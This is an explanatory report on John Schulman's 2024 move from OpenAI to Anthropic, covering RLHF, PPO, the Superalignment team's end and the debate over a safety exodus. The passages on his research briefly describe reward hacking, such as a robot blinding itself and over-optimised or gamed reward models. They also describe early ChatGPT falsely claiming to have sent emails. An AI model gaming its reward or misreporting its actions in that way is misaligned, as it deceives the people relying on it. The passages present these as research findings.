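# John Schulman's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024

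## Who was John Schulman, and how did he come to lead alignment at OpenAI?

John Schulman is an American artificial intelligence researcher and a cofounder of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In May 2024 he became OpenAI's head of alignment science, leading research on making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the values that people intend. On 5 August 2024, less than three months later, he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees.

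Several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left in 2024, and many commentators counted Schulman among them, although he said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment. He had spent most of his career on the training methods that made OpenAI's products work, but he took over alignment from a colleague who had resigned in open disagreement with the company's leaders.

### Alignment, post-training and RLHF

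In language models, the gap between what people want and what the system does first appears in pre-training, the first stage of training. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman explained that a model at this stage learns to imitate the web by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The model can then continue almost any document in almost any voice, but it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is the further training that turns this raw model into a usable assistant.

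Much of OpenAI's post-training relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Schulman co-wrote, describes the method. The team first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, with the help of 40 hired labelers. The labelers then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

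Labelers' small habits end up in the model. Suppose a user asks for help planning a holiday. One draft reply asks about her destination and budget, and the other is a full itinerary in bullet points. A labeler who sees only that one message will tend to find the itinerary more complete. The reward model learns this preference, and after enough training the assistant writes long bulleted answers where a short question would have helped her more. Schulman offered Patel roughly this explanation as a possible reason why chatbots are so wordy, adding that people also just like bullet points.

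The method worked well by the standards of 2022. Labelers preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, even though the new model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues worked on OpenAI's alignment team, and they called their work alignment in the restricted sense that the models followed the preferences of a particular group of labelers and researchers, not human values in general. The work also made the models much easier to sell. Alignment and product development overlapped in this way throughout Schulman's career at OpenAI, so it is hard to classify him as a specialist in either.

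### What PPO does

Schulman had also designed the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF used. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, years before anyone built a chatbot with it. This kind of algorithm learns from a batch of its own recent behaviour, which is a reliable guide only to similar behaviour. If the system changes too much in response to one batch, it can end up performing far worse than before.

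PPO limits how far each update can move the model. For every action it takes the ratio *r* between the probability that the new version of the model gives that action and the probability that the old version gave it. A second quantity, the advantage *A*, estimates how much better or worse than expected the action turned out. Training then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

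where "clip" holds *r* inside the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2.

In a language model, the action is the choice of the next token. Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 10% and ε is 0.2. If the token turned out well, raising its probability above 12% does not improve the objective any further. If it turned out badly, lowering its probability below 8% does not either. Clipping removes the incentive for a bigger change but does not forbid one. Because the objective takes the minimum of the two terms, a change for the worse still counts in full.

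In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, training with no limit averaged −0.39 and training with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, on a scale where random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Researchers are still working out why and when the method converges, as in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

### From algorithms to ChatGPT

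Schulman cofounded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before he finished his doctorate at UC Berkeley, and went on to lead the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of the university. He told Patel that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had not completely convinced him, and that he redirected his own work and his team's to language models only after GPT-3. He then worked on WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser, and concluded that its successor should be conversational because people always want to ask follow-up questions.

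His team spent most of 2022 building that successor on GPT-3.5, which had finished training early that year. Early versions would produce false claims of having sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of responses explaining the model's limits were enough to fix this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention. He was encouraged that fairly simple training could considerably reduce faults, such as blatant fabrication, that other people thought were built into language models.

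By May 2024 Schulman was co-leading post-training. He credited post-training with most of GPT-4's improvement since its first release, about 100 points on a scale that rates chatbots by head-to-head comparison.

### His alignment research before 2024

Schulman's interest in alignment goes back at least to June 2016, six months after OpenAI began, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). He was the only OpenAI researcher among the six authors; two of the others, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later cofounded Anthropic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that researchers could study AI accidents with ordinary experiments and without invoking superintelligent machines. It described five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The other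 three problems were how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to keep it reliable in conditions that differ from its training.

The robot that blinds itself is an example of reward hacking, and much of Schulman's later research concerns the same weakness in language models. In 2022, Schulman, Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when RLHF optimizes a reward model's score so hard that the score keeps rising after the answers stop improving.

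A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared training a reward model for mathematics on final answers alone with training it on a verdict for every step. Schulman was a coauthor, as were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who would soon lead OpenAI's work on controlling more advanced AI. Human labelers graded about 800,000 steps. The reward model trained on these grades picked out correct solutions to 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On new exam questions it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. The researchers also saw a benefit for alignment, because rewarding each step gives a model less to gain from reaching the right answer by bad reasoning.

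Later research has weakened both claims. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, learning from final outcomes needs little more data than learning from steps, which suggests that any gap in practice comes from the algorithms. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned judge of steps can itself be gamed.

The last of these papers, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), lists Schulman under OpenAI, although the November 2024 version came out after he had left. The team had noticed that some labelers, when ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. To fix this, they broke the desired behaviour into short yes-or-no statements, had a language model check each reply against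 them, and added the result directly to the reward during training. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the gain over that baseline was modest. The team contrasted their detailed rules with the broader guidelines of Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, so Schulman was already working on one of his next employer's main problems.

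It is hard to tell from the author lists what Schulman contributed to these papers. He is second of three authors on the 2022 study with Gao and Hilton, but his name comes well down the list on the others. Still, the papers show that he was interested in alignment before 2024, particularly in the training signal and what goes wrong when it measures the wrong thing.

### The end of the Superalignment team

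In July 2023 OpenAI set up a separate group, the Superalignment team, to work on the longer-term problem of how to control AI more capable than people. Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Leike. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to that amount. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One added that nobody had ever defined the promise, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. All six were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond, so the story comes from one side. Five said that matters got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote,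 fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back, but the sixth said the shortage had been there from the start.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and gave his reasons two days later, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time. Kahn quotes his most widely repeated line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and his complaint that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The complaint about compute is the best support for the anonymous accounts because Leike made it under his own name.

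OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, and moved its work into the company's wider research (Goldman, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach built on rigorous testing and tight feedback from the models under development, much as Schulman had been working for years.

### What Schulman took over

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that included Schulman under his new title, "Head of Alignment Science" (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led the committee, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chaired it. The other staff members were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations for the full board to review. Schulman announced his departure about three weeks before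 the 90 days were up.

OpenAI said less about Schulman's duties. A spokesperson told CIO Dive that he had taken on an expanded role, and that the company would coordinate this research "within research instead of as a separate effort", a structure it believed would suit long-term safety work better. The company expected its investment to grow, but the spokesperson gave no figure to replace the 20%. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* adds OpenAI's statement that the dissolved team's work would continue under the research unit and Schulman. He therefore took over Leike's subject but not his team. Leike announced on the same day, 28 May, that he had joined Anthropic.

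The committee continued without Schulman. OpenAI later made it an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, Schulman's coauthor on the 2016 paper and the 2022 RLHF paper, will join it.

### What he expected from human-level AI

Schulman's interview with Patel came out on 15 May 2024, the day of Leike's two-word post. In it, Schulman was still speaking as a leader of post-training. Patel asked what the plan was if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work, arrived within a year. Schulman answered that OpenAI might want to "slow down a little bit on training and deployment" until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. He said it could hold off on training the next, smarter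 version, test the system in a sealed-off environment, or limit how widely people could use it. He did not expect AGI within a year, but said it could be two or three years away, which was "still pretty soon".

For that case he wanted the large developers to coordinate. If one company held back alone, its rivals would catch up, and a race to stay ahead might mean compromising on safety. So they would all have to accept limits, which might include pausing further training, pausing deployment, or banning riskier kinds of training. He thought a deal was possible because so few organisations could afford to build the largest models, though he was unsure how long it could last. When Patel asked what everyone would be waiting for, Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that." He then described a good outcome, in which developers had solved the technical problems of alignment well enough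 to release very capable systems that did what people wanted and resisted catastrophic misuse.

He hoped a pause would never be necessary. He preferred that companies keep releasing slightly better models, improve safety in step with ability, and slow down if things began to look frightening. After a sudden jump in ability, he would want much harsher testing than usual and constant monitoring of any model they released.

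Schulman was giving his own opinions, nearly all of them conditional, and he cited no existing OpenAI plan for a pause. But he was responsible for training the company's main product, and he was saying on the record that its developers might have to stop. He sounded calmer about the present. RLHF felt "very safe" to him because the model's only objective is to produce a message that people approve of. He was less sure about models that carry out long tasks with tools, where training might reward strange behaviour along the way, and he doubted that current methods would be enough once the stakes were higher. Patel's last question was when AI would replace Schulman's own job, and Schulman answered, "Maybe five years."

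## What reasons did Schulman give, and what other reasons have been reported?

Schulman explained his decision in a short note that he sent to his OpenAI colleagues and posted on X on 5 August 2024. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do technical work himself again, and that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment at OpenAI. According to another outlet's summary, The Wall Street Journal reported less than two months later that he was frustrated with conflict inside the company. Both accounts can be true, because the only reason Schulman ruled out was a lack of support for alignment.

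### The departure note

Most of the coverage drew on one paragraph of Schulman's note, which a post on the forum LessWrong, *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, reproduces. His first reason was a "desire to deepen my focus on AI alignment". This is slightly odd coming from a head of alignment science, but he had held that title for less than three months. Before that he spent years on post-training, where alignment and product work were hard to separate.

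He also wanted to "return to hands-on technical work". By 2024 he was leading other researchers and sitting on a committee that advised the board, and the company had grown very quickly. The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees, 80% of whom had joined since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Schulman had helped start OpenAI as a small research lab and may well have missed running his own experiments. But he could presumably have asked for a research job there without management duties, so this reason alone does not explain the move.

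Schulman said he chose Anthropic because he expected to gain new perspectives there and to work with "people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". Later in the note he mentioned that OpenAI was the only company he had worked for, which helps explain the wish for new perspectives. Leike was already at Anthropic, as were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had written the 2016 safety paper with Schulman. Some readers may see the remark about people as a tactful comparison with OpenAI, which had lost both leaders of its Superalignment team that May, though Schulman did not make the comparison himself.

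Schulman wrote that he was not leaving "due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area". He called the decision a personal one, based on how he wanted to focus his efforts in the next phase of his career. "Personal" here seems to mean that it was about his own work, as he did not mention his health, his family or anything else outside work.

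The rest of the note was warm. According to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*, Schulman was proud of "building an unusual and unprecedented company with a public benefit mission". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, quotes him as confident that OpenAI and his old teams would "continue to thrive without me". Schulman wrote that post-training was "in good hands" and had a "deep bench of amazing talent", and that the alignment team was "coming together with some promising projects". (Wccftech quotes both remarks but wrongly applies the second to post-training as well.) "Coming together" is modest praise and suggests that the group was still forming, as one would expect so soon after OpenAI had broken up the Superalignment team.

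### The replies

Altman replied publicly, calling Schulman "a brilliant researcher, a deep thinker about product and society" and a great friend to everyone at OpenAI, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He recalled talking about AGI with Schulman when they first met, in a café at Berkeley, and said Schulman's perspective had informed the company's early strategy. In a statement that ARY News printed, an OpenAI spokesperson thanked Schulman for his "dedicated efforts in advancing alignment research" and for laying a strong foundation for others to build on.

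Leike wrote, "Very excited to be working together again!" Three months earlier he had complained about a shortage of the support that Schulman was now praising, but he did not mention this in his reply, which NBC Miami quotes from a CNBC report. Neither Altman nor the spokesperson added to Schulman's reasons or questioned them.

### Was OpenAI investing in alignment?

The sentence about investment is the easiest part of the note to check, and a good deal of evidence from that spring counts against it. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind", a phrase that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) quoted when Schulman left. Kahn's anonymous sources said that the team never got close to its promised 20% of computing power. Goldman's *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) reported that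 by 23 May the shortfall was one of several stories damaging Altman, alongside leaks about the company's treatment of former employees.

In a post that appears in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and promised that it would do it. In a longer joint answer, he and Brockman promised to "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales", but neither statement included an amount.

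Shortly before Schulman left, at the end of July or the start of August, Altman said on X that OpenAI was still committed to keeping 20% of its computing resources for safety initiatives, according to NBC Miami. He also said in the post that the company was negotiating an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, early access to its next foundation model.

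This promise was looser than the original, which pledged the 20% to the Superalignment team alone. That team no longer existed, so the computing power had to go somewhere else, but "safety initiatives" could cover many things, including routine tests of new products. If OpenAI spent 5% of its computing power on controlling future systems and 15% on making the current chatbot refuse dangerous requests, it would meet the 2024 commitment but fall well short of the 2023 one. Altman's post therefore supports Schulman's claim that the leaders were committed to the area, but it is weak evidence that researchers were getting the chips.

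Leike and Schulman may both have been right, since they were partly talking about different periods. Leike was describing the time up to his resignation in May, whereas Schulman ran alignment from May to August. By then OpenAI had been through weeks of bad publicity about neglecting safety, so it had an obvious reason to give Leike's successor what he asked for. A spokesperson had said in May that the company expected its investment to grow.

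The Superalignment team also wanted a large, dedicated share of computing power for problems that might be years away, whereas much of Schulman's research was about improving how OpenAI trained its current models, which the company had every commercial reason to fund. The Star similarly reports that the Superalignment team had focused on harms that might be years away, while the group under Schulman also studied near-term risks. A company could easily support work like Schulman's well while giving the Superalignment team too little.

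Leike's criticism was also broader. He objected to OpenAI's priorities and to its "safety culture and processes", which include how carefully a company tests a product and who can delay a launch. Schulman vouched for the leaders' support for alignment research but did not address those other issues.

Schulman wrote that the leaders "have been" very committed. This could refer to the Superalignment team's whole existence, since he worked at OpenAI throughout it, or only to the months in which he was in charge. The broader meaning is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint and with what six people told Kahn. The narrower meaning doesn't conflict with those accounts, and it seems more likely because the rest of Schulman's paragraph is about his own situation. Schulman was in a better position to know about the months after May than Leike, who had left.

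### The Wall Street Journal's account

The Journal's article appeared on 27 September 2024. According to Slashdot's short summary, published under the same headline, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), more than 20 researchers and executives had left OpenAI that year amid tension between its nonprofit mission and its new focus on profit. Employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing.

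The technology site Beebom published a longer summary in October, according to which Schulman was disappointed that OpenAI had failed to bring Sutskever back, frustrated over internal conflicts, and unhappy that the company had moved away from its original mission. The account is second-hand, and Beebom does not quote Schulman or identify the person who described his feelings. The complaint about the mission deserves particular caution because it was the theme of the whole article, and anyone condensing a long story about many departures could easily attribute that theme to each person in it.

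The disappointment over Sutskever is more specific. After the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, Sutskever stopped coming to the office. Altman and Brockman tried to win him back, bringing cards and letters from researchers and engineers, and at one point he suggested that he would return. Brockman then told him that OpenAI was withdrawing the offer. Schulman had founded the company with Sutskever and written papers with him, so he very likely cared. But he did not leave when Sutskever did. He took on a bigger job and stayed until August, so this disappointment alone was probably not enough to make him leave.

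There was certainly internal conflict at OpenAI that could have frustrated him. Three former executives told the Times that Aleksander Madry, who had led the Preparedness team, switched to other research after a dispute about where he and his team belonged in the company. The team studied catastrophic risks. According to Beebom's summary, the Journal also reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check the results, because Altman wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. Later checks found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standards for persuasion, though the company maintains that it was safe to release. Schulman was co-leading post-training at about this time and probably saw the rush firsthand, but Beebom does not connect it with his decision.

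None of these motives contradicts what Schulman wrote. He could have been tired of conflict among OpenAI's leaders and still truthfully said that he wasn't leaving over a lack of support for his research. He could also have been proud of helping build a company "with a public benefit mission" while worrying about where it was heading. If the Journal's sources were right, Schulman left some of his reasons out of the note without necessarily writing anything false.

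Nothing suggests that Schulman planned his exit with the two other leaders whose news broke that day. Brockman announced a sabbatical until the end of the year, and Peter Deng, a product leader, had also left. The Information, which broke the story, reported that the three moves "appear to be unrelated to one another". This makes a joint protest less likely, though each could still have had his own complaints.

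### Exit agreements and the limits of a farewell

OpenAI had asked some departing employees to sign agreements under which they would lose their shares, potentially worth millions of dollars, if they publicly criticised the company. Anyone who had signed had a strong reason to be polite or say nothing, so a friendly farewell may not have reflected their views.

The terms became public in May 2024. OpenAI then said it would not take equity away from people who refused to sign, and Altman said he had not known about the provision. In early June a researcher, Todor Markov, resigned over the issue in a message to colleagues that the Times later saw. He argued that the leaders had repeatedly misled employees about it and so could not be trusted to build AGI.

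OpenAI had already stopped threatening people's shares when Schulman left, about two months after Markov, so that threat is a poor explanation for his friendly tone. People could also leave and criticise the company openly, as Leike and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, did in May. In her farewell, which Goldman quotes, Krueger warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them.

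A bigger problem with inferring motives from the note is that people in these jobs write courteous farewells whether they are happy or not, so Schulman's compliments to OpenAI are weak evidence of what he thought of it. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, yet in his farewell six months later he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. When Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, he praised its "stimulating research environment" and its "kind and talented people", and said only that he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". Goldman (2025) reported that it was still unclear why he had left.

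Schulman's denial about alignment support deserves more weight. Nobody expects a farewell to discuss research funding, so he could have left it out. He was also writing primarily to his colleagues, some of whom worked on alignment and knew what support they were getting. He had reasons to keep complaints to himself, since he was leaving friends and a young team behind, and after the events of May he must have known that reporters would seize on any criticism. Those reasons could explain why he didn't mention Sutskever or the company's quarrels, but they do much less to explain why he would volunteer praise for the leaders' investment if he thought it undeserved.

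## Was his move part of a safety exodus?

Many reports of Schulman's move included his denial, but people still disagreed about what the move meant. Some took the exodus reading, that he was the latest safety researcher to leave in a wave of departures caused by OpenAI's treatment of safety. Others took the move as a sign that OpenAI was in trouble, that human-level AI was further off than the company suggested, or simply that Anthropic was good at hiring.

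### How people explained the move

Futurism ran the line "Another AI safety scientist has left OpenAI" under its headline, *OpenAI Cofounder Quits to Join Rival Started by Other Defectors*. The article itself was more careful. In it, Harrison Dupré quoted Schulman's denial and summed up his position, with some irony, as "It's not OpenAI — it's him." She also noted that a group made up mostly of OpenAI staff had published an open letter in June calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought Schulman had been the most senior safety-minded person at the company.

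Other reporters repeated the denial with little comment. Shakeel Hashim, who writes the AI newsletter Transformer, gave Schulman's reason and his denial in a single sentence and offered no theory of his own. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI co-founders step back as Schulman leaves for rival Anthropic* said that he would focus on safety at Anthropic but that safety concerns had not driven his decision.

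Later coverage could easily omit Schulman's denial. In October, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Sutskever and Schulman had both left "to boost their focus on safe AI". That is a fair account of Schulman's stated goal. But Meyer had just described many of the year's resignations as explicitly or probably related to OpenAI's shifting stance on safety, and he didn't mention the denial. His readers could reasonably conclude that Schulman had left because OpenAI was neglecting safety, when Schulman had said only that he was leaving to work on it.

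Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, focused more on the company as a whole. When the news broke, he wrote that OpenAI might become "the WeWork of AI", after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019. He pointed to large losses, an apparent morale problem, the lack of a GPT-5, and competitors that were catching up while Meta gave similar technology away. He also suggested that the board that fired Altman might have been right not to trust him. That week, Transformer quoted Marcus's argument for outside control, which was that the public "can't trust giant, privately held AI startups to govern themselves".

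Marcus doubted that OpenAI could justify its $80 billion valuation or raise money at a higher one. Meyer reported that by late October OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Marcus's remark about morale held up better, since reports of infighting among executives appeared within weeks.

Other sceptics thought the departures were a bad sign for OpenAI's technology. The developer Benjamin De Kraker asked why anyone with equity in a company "about to crack AGI within one or two years" would leave. Ars Technica built its report *Major shifts at OpenAI spark skepticism about impending AGI timelines* around his question, and speculated that GPT-5 might not arrive until the following year. Marcus, whom it also cited, thought language models had stalled at about the level of GPT-4, but they soon went well past it. The report included a reply from Microsoft's chief technology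 officer, Kevin Scott, who expected larger models to keep improving and asked for patience.

De Kraker's question fits Schulman badly. He had told Patel in May that AGI might be two or three years away, and he would have had little reason to join another company trying to build it if he thought the technology had stalled.

The simplest explanation was competition for staff. The Observer's headline on 7 August was *OpenAI Is Rapidly Losing Senior Members to Rival Anthropic* (2024), and Ars Technica suggested that these losses might have hurt OpenAI most. A report covered by Fortune (2025) supports the general point. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

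The ratio was worse for Google DeepMind, at almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. DeepMind had not recently fired and rehired its chief executive or broken up a Superalignment team, so Anthropic must have attracted people for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's problems. Size may also explain part of the gap, because a young, fast-growing company has many jobs to fill and few people to lose. Still, competition for talent and concern about safety are hard to separate. Anthropic's founders had reportedly left OpenAI because they worried that it was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards, and the resulting reputation for taking safety seriously was part of what Anthropic could offer recruits.

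### Brockman, Deng and the count of founders

The news about Schulman seemed more dramatic because it came with news about Brockman and Deng. Schulman was the only one of the three who worked on alignment, and their moves seemed unrelated, but The Information concluded that OpenAI's leadership had "yet to stabilize" after Altman's firing and return.

Brockman wrote that his sabbatical would be his first chance to relax since co-founding OpenAI nine years earlier, and added that "we still have a safe AGI to build". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #76*, a weekly survey of AI news, suspected that the sabbatical might be a polite way of leaving. A prediction market put the chance of Brockman's return at 53%, and Mowshowitz said he would bet against it if he had to trade. Marcus found Brockman's leave the most shocking of the three moves.

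Brockman should not be counted among the people who left OpenAI in 2024, whatever the reason for his break. He was back by 12 November 2024, several weeks early, and OpenAI confirmed to BNN Bloomberg (2024) that he had returned. He told employees that he was working with Altman on a new role focused on the company's technical challenges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three-month break*. Almost two years later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that he was still there and taking a larger part at every level of the company.

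Peter Deng, a vice-president in charge of consumer products, had joined OpenAI in 2023 after working at Meta, Uber and Airtable. He had apparently left before that week. A spokesperson told the South China Morning Post that he had gone "in recent months", and OpenAI told TechCrunch that he had left "some time ago", according to a report that The Catalyst reprinted as *OpenAI co-founder Schulman leaves for Anthropic, Brockman takes extended leave*. No report linked his departure to safety.

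Brockman's leave also explains why news outlets disagreed about how many of OpenAI's 11 founders remained. The Catalyst counted three: Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba, who led work on language and code generation. The South China Morning Post counted two because it left Brockman out while he was away, and the Observer wrote of two "active" members. After Brockman came back, BNN Bloomberg counted three.

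Most of OpenAI's founders had left, but at different times and for different things, so their departures may not amount to a shared judgment on the company. Andrej Karpathy left in February 2024 and started an education venture, while Sutskever left in May and founded Safe Superintelligence. Clark, in *The AI Founder Exodus*, placed Schulman in a trend of founders leaving their companies "left and right" across Silicon Valley, which has no particular connection with safety.

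### How many safety researchers had left?

The best-known figure supporting the idea of a safety exodus came three weeks after Schulman's announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). Goldman listed Schulman among those who had recently left, along with Todor Markov and six others, and noted that Sutskever and Leike had gone before them.

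This was one former employee's informed estimate. Kokotajlo had friends who still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, so he was well placed to know who had left, but he had been out of the company for four months and had strong views about it. OpenAI did not answer at first, but a day later a spokesperson said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In the statement as Goldman reported it, OpenAI neither disputed the figures nor offered its own.

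The estimate covered people who worked on the risks of future, much more capable systems. It left out those who worked on the safety of current models, and Goldman wrote that OpenAI still employed such people. She also reported that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Later articles in the same magazine used broader terms that make the loss sound larger than the one Kokotajlo described. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, wrote that half of the company's "AI safety staff" had left, and Meyer wrote of half its "safety-focused staff".

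It is debatable whether Schulman belongs in the count, since he had taken over alignment only that May, after years of work on reinforcement learning and then post-training. Leaving him out lowers the share of staff who left only from 47% (14 of 30) to 45% (13 of 29). The estimate is therefore good evidence of a wave of departures among AGI safety staff, but it reveals little about any one person who left.

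Kokotajlo attributed the departures to "people sort of individually giving up", without coordinating, as OpenAI turned towards products. He suspected that most of them shared his belief that the company was fairly close to AGI and wasn't ready for it. De Kraker had inferred the opposite from many of the same departures. Kokotajlo also complained of a "chilling effect" on anyone who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and of the communications and lobbying staff's growing influence over what could be published.

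But Goldman noted that he could not say why everyone had resigned, and the people she named did not all give the same reason. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, and Markov resigned because he thought its leaders had misled employees about their exit agreements. Both men criticized the leadership, so it is understandable to group them together, but Schulman did not publicly criticize it.

### How well the exodus reading fits Schulman

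The order of events is suspicious. Leike resigned in May, and Schulman, who took over alignment from him, left in August for the company Leike had joined. One resignation could result from a bad relationship between a researcher and his managers, but two heads of alignment leaving within three months makes it more likely that something was wrong with the job itself, whether the resources, the authority or the politics around it.

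Their shared destination is weaker evidence of a safety exodus than it seems. Only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, and fewer still employed many people to study how to align them. Anyone who wanted to keep doing that research outside OpenAI had few employers to choose from, and Anthropic was an obvious choice even for someone with no complaint about OpenAI.

Mowshowitz argued that Schulman's explanation, which he called a "cover story", was implausible. If anyone had a good reason to stay despite everything, he thought, it was Schulman, because a cofounder whom the leadership trusted could win support for alignment at OpenAI and act as a counterweight when others wanted to hurry. He also thought that OpenAI could surely have let Schulman do hands-on work, and that a refusal would be a very bad sign about the company. Mowshowitz had talked with Schulman, admired him,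 and thought him a very good choice to continue the work after Sutskever and Leike left.

Mowshowitz's argument depends on Schulman wanting to be wherever he had the most influence, which many good researchers don't want. Influence at a company of OpenAI's size means meetings, hiring, and arguments over chips, and Schulman said he wanted to get back to technical work. He could have knowingly given up a powerful position because he preferred research. Even if his explanation was incomplete, Mowshowitz's reasoning does not show what was missing. Frustration with his colleagues, which The Wall Street Journal later reported, would explain a puzzling exit just as well as a dispute about safety would. Mowshowitz said he had no private information that would help to judge the decision.

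He also had to correct his post, which had said Schulman was in charge of model safety. Lilian Weng had that job, while Schulman ran alignment. The mistake was easy to make because "safety" at OpenAI covered everything from refusing dangerous requests to controlling systems that did not yet exist. But it matters because the argument that there was an exodus depends on treating people with quite different jobs as one group.

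### People who left later

Two sets of departures that autumn help show that people who left OpenAI in the same year didn't necessarily leave for the same reason. Miles Brundage, who led the team that studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, announced in October that he was leaving, and OpenAI disbanded his team. According to Meyer, Brundage wrote in a long post that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish, and that he expected people to take his warnings more seriously if they came from outside the industry.

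Brundage's complaint about publishing matches Kokotajlo's, which is direct evidence that their departures shared a cause. There is no such evidence for Schulman, whose note did not mention publication. Brundage's case also shows that a person can leave over matters close to safety and stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, and he encouraged people to work there even though he thought no leading developer was ready for AGI.

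The other departures involved people much closer to Schulman. In his full note, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Schulman thanked "Mira and Bob" for putting a lot of faith in him and credited "Barret" with building the post-training team. Seven weeks later, Mira Murati (chief technology officer), Bob McGrew (chief research officer) and Barret Zoph (a vice-president of research) announced on the same day that they were leaving. Hetzner reported that Altman described the exits as amicable and uncoordinated.

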